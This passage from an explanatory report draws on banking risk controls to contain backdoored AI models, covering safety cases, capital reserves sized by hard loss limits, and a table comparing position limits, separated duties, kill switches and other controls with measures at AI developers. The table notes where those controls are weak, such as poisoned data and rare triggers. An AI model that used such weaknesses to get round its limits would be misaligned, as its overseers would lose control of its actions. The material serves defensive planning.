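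*Managing frontier AI risk* also introduces safety cases, which are arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. A safety case would be weak if it depended on scans finding no backdoor. A stronger one would show that, even with a backdoor, the model could not reach the internet, spend more than a fixed sum or change its own permissions. Reviewers can test each of those claims without inspecting the model's weights.

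### How much money to set aside

Banks hold capital against losses that their other controls fail to prevent. Part of this capital covers operational risk, which includes fraud by employees and failures of computer systems. In Britain, the PRA can set an additional capital requirement for an individual bank under Pillar 2A. Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA PS15/26 Pillar 2A review phase 1* (2026) reports that revised policies take effect on 1 January 2027.

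Setting a reserve requires an estimate of how often losses happen and how large they are. Under the international rules known as Basel II, banks that used their own models of operational risk had to hold enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. Decades of data on card fraud and clerical errors make such an estimate at least conceivable. For backdoors, suppose a developer has run 60 models for a year each without an incident. By the same rule of thumb as for random tests, the yearly rate could still be as high as 3/60, or 5% per model, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 model-years without an incident. Even that record could understate the risk, because someone who planted a backdoor may be waiting to use it.

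The size of the loss is just as uncertain. If it could be anything from $1 million to $10 billion, and the yearly probability anything from zero to 5%, the expected yearly loss is between zero and $500 million, which is too wide a range for setting a sensible reserve.

Insurance may not fill the gap. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a finding that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in cover.

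A hard limit on losses makes a reserve workable. If the invoice model can lose at most $5 million before someone notices, its owner can set aside $5 million without having to estimate how likely the loss is. A manager who wants to raise the daily limit from $1 million to $10 million then has to find another $45 million for the reserve, and may decide that the model does not need the higher limit. But a reserve covers only losses that money can make good. If a database is stolen, the developer can compensate customers but cannot make their data private again.

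| Bank control | What it observes | Counterpart at an AI developer | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position limits | Size of holdings | Caps on spending, permissions and network access, enforced outside the model | Yes, for actions the developer can measure and block. Weak for advice and code. |
| Separated duties | Who carried out each step | Different people for data, training, testing and release; two-person access to weights | Yes, against direct edits and chosen random numbers. Weak against poisoned data. |
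| Compulsory leave | What goes wrong while someone is away | Rotating who runs each training run | Hardly at all for a finished model. Possibly, if the planter must replant the backdoor in each version. |
| Independent price checks | Valuations against outside quotes | A separate decision on the largest cases; comparison with outcomes | Yes, for each case checked. Averages will not reveal a rare trigger. |
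| Kill switch | Losses or unusual activity | A central halt, with an independent fallback | Yes, once someone or something notices a symptom. |
| Capital | Past losses and their size | Money set aside for harm from the model | Only where a hard limit caps the loss and money can repair it. |
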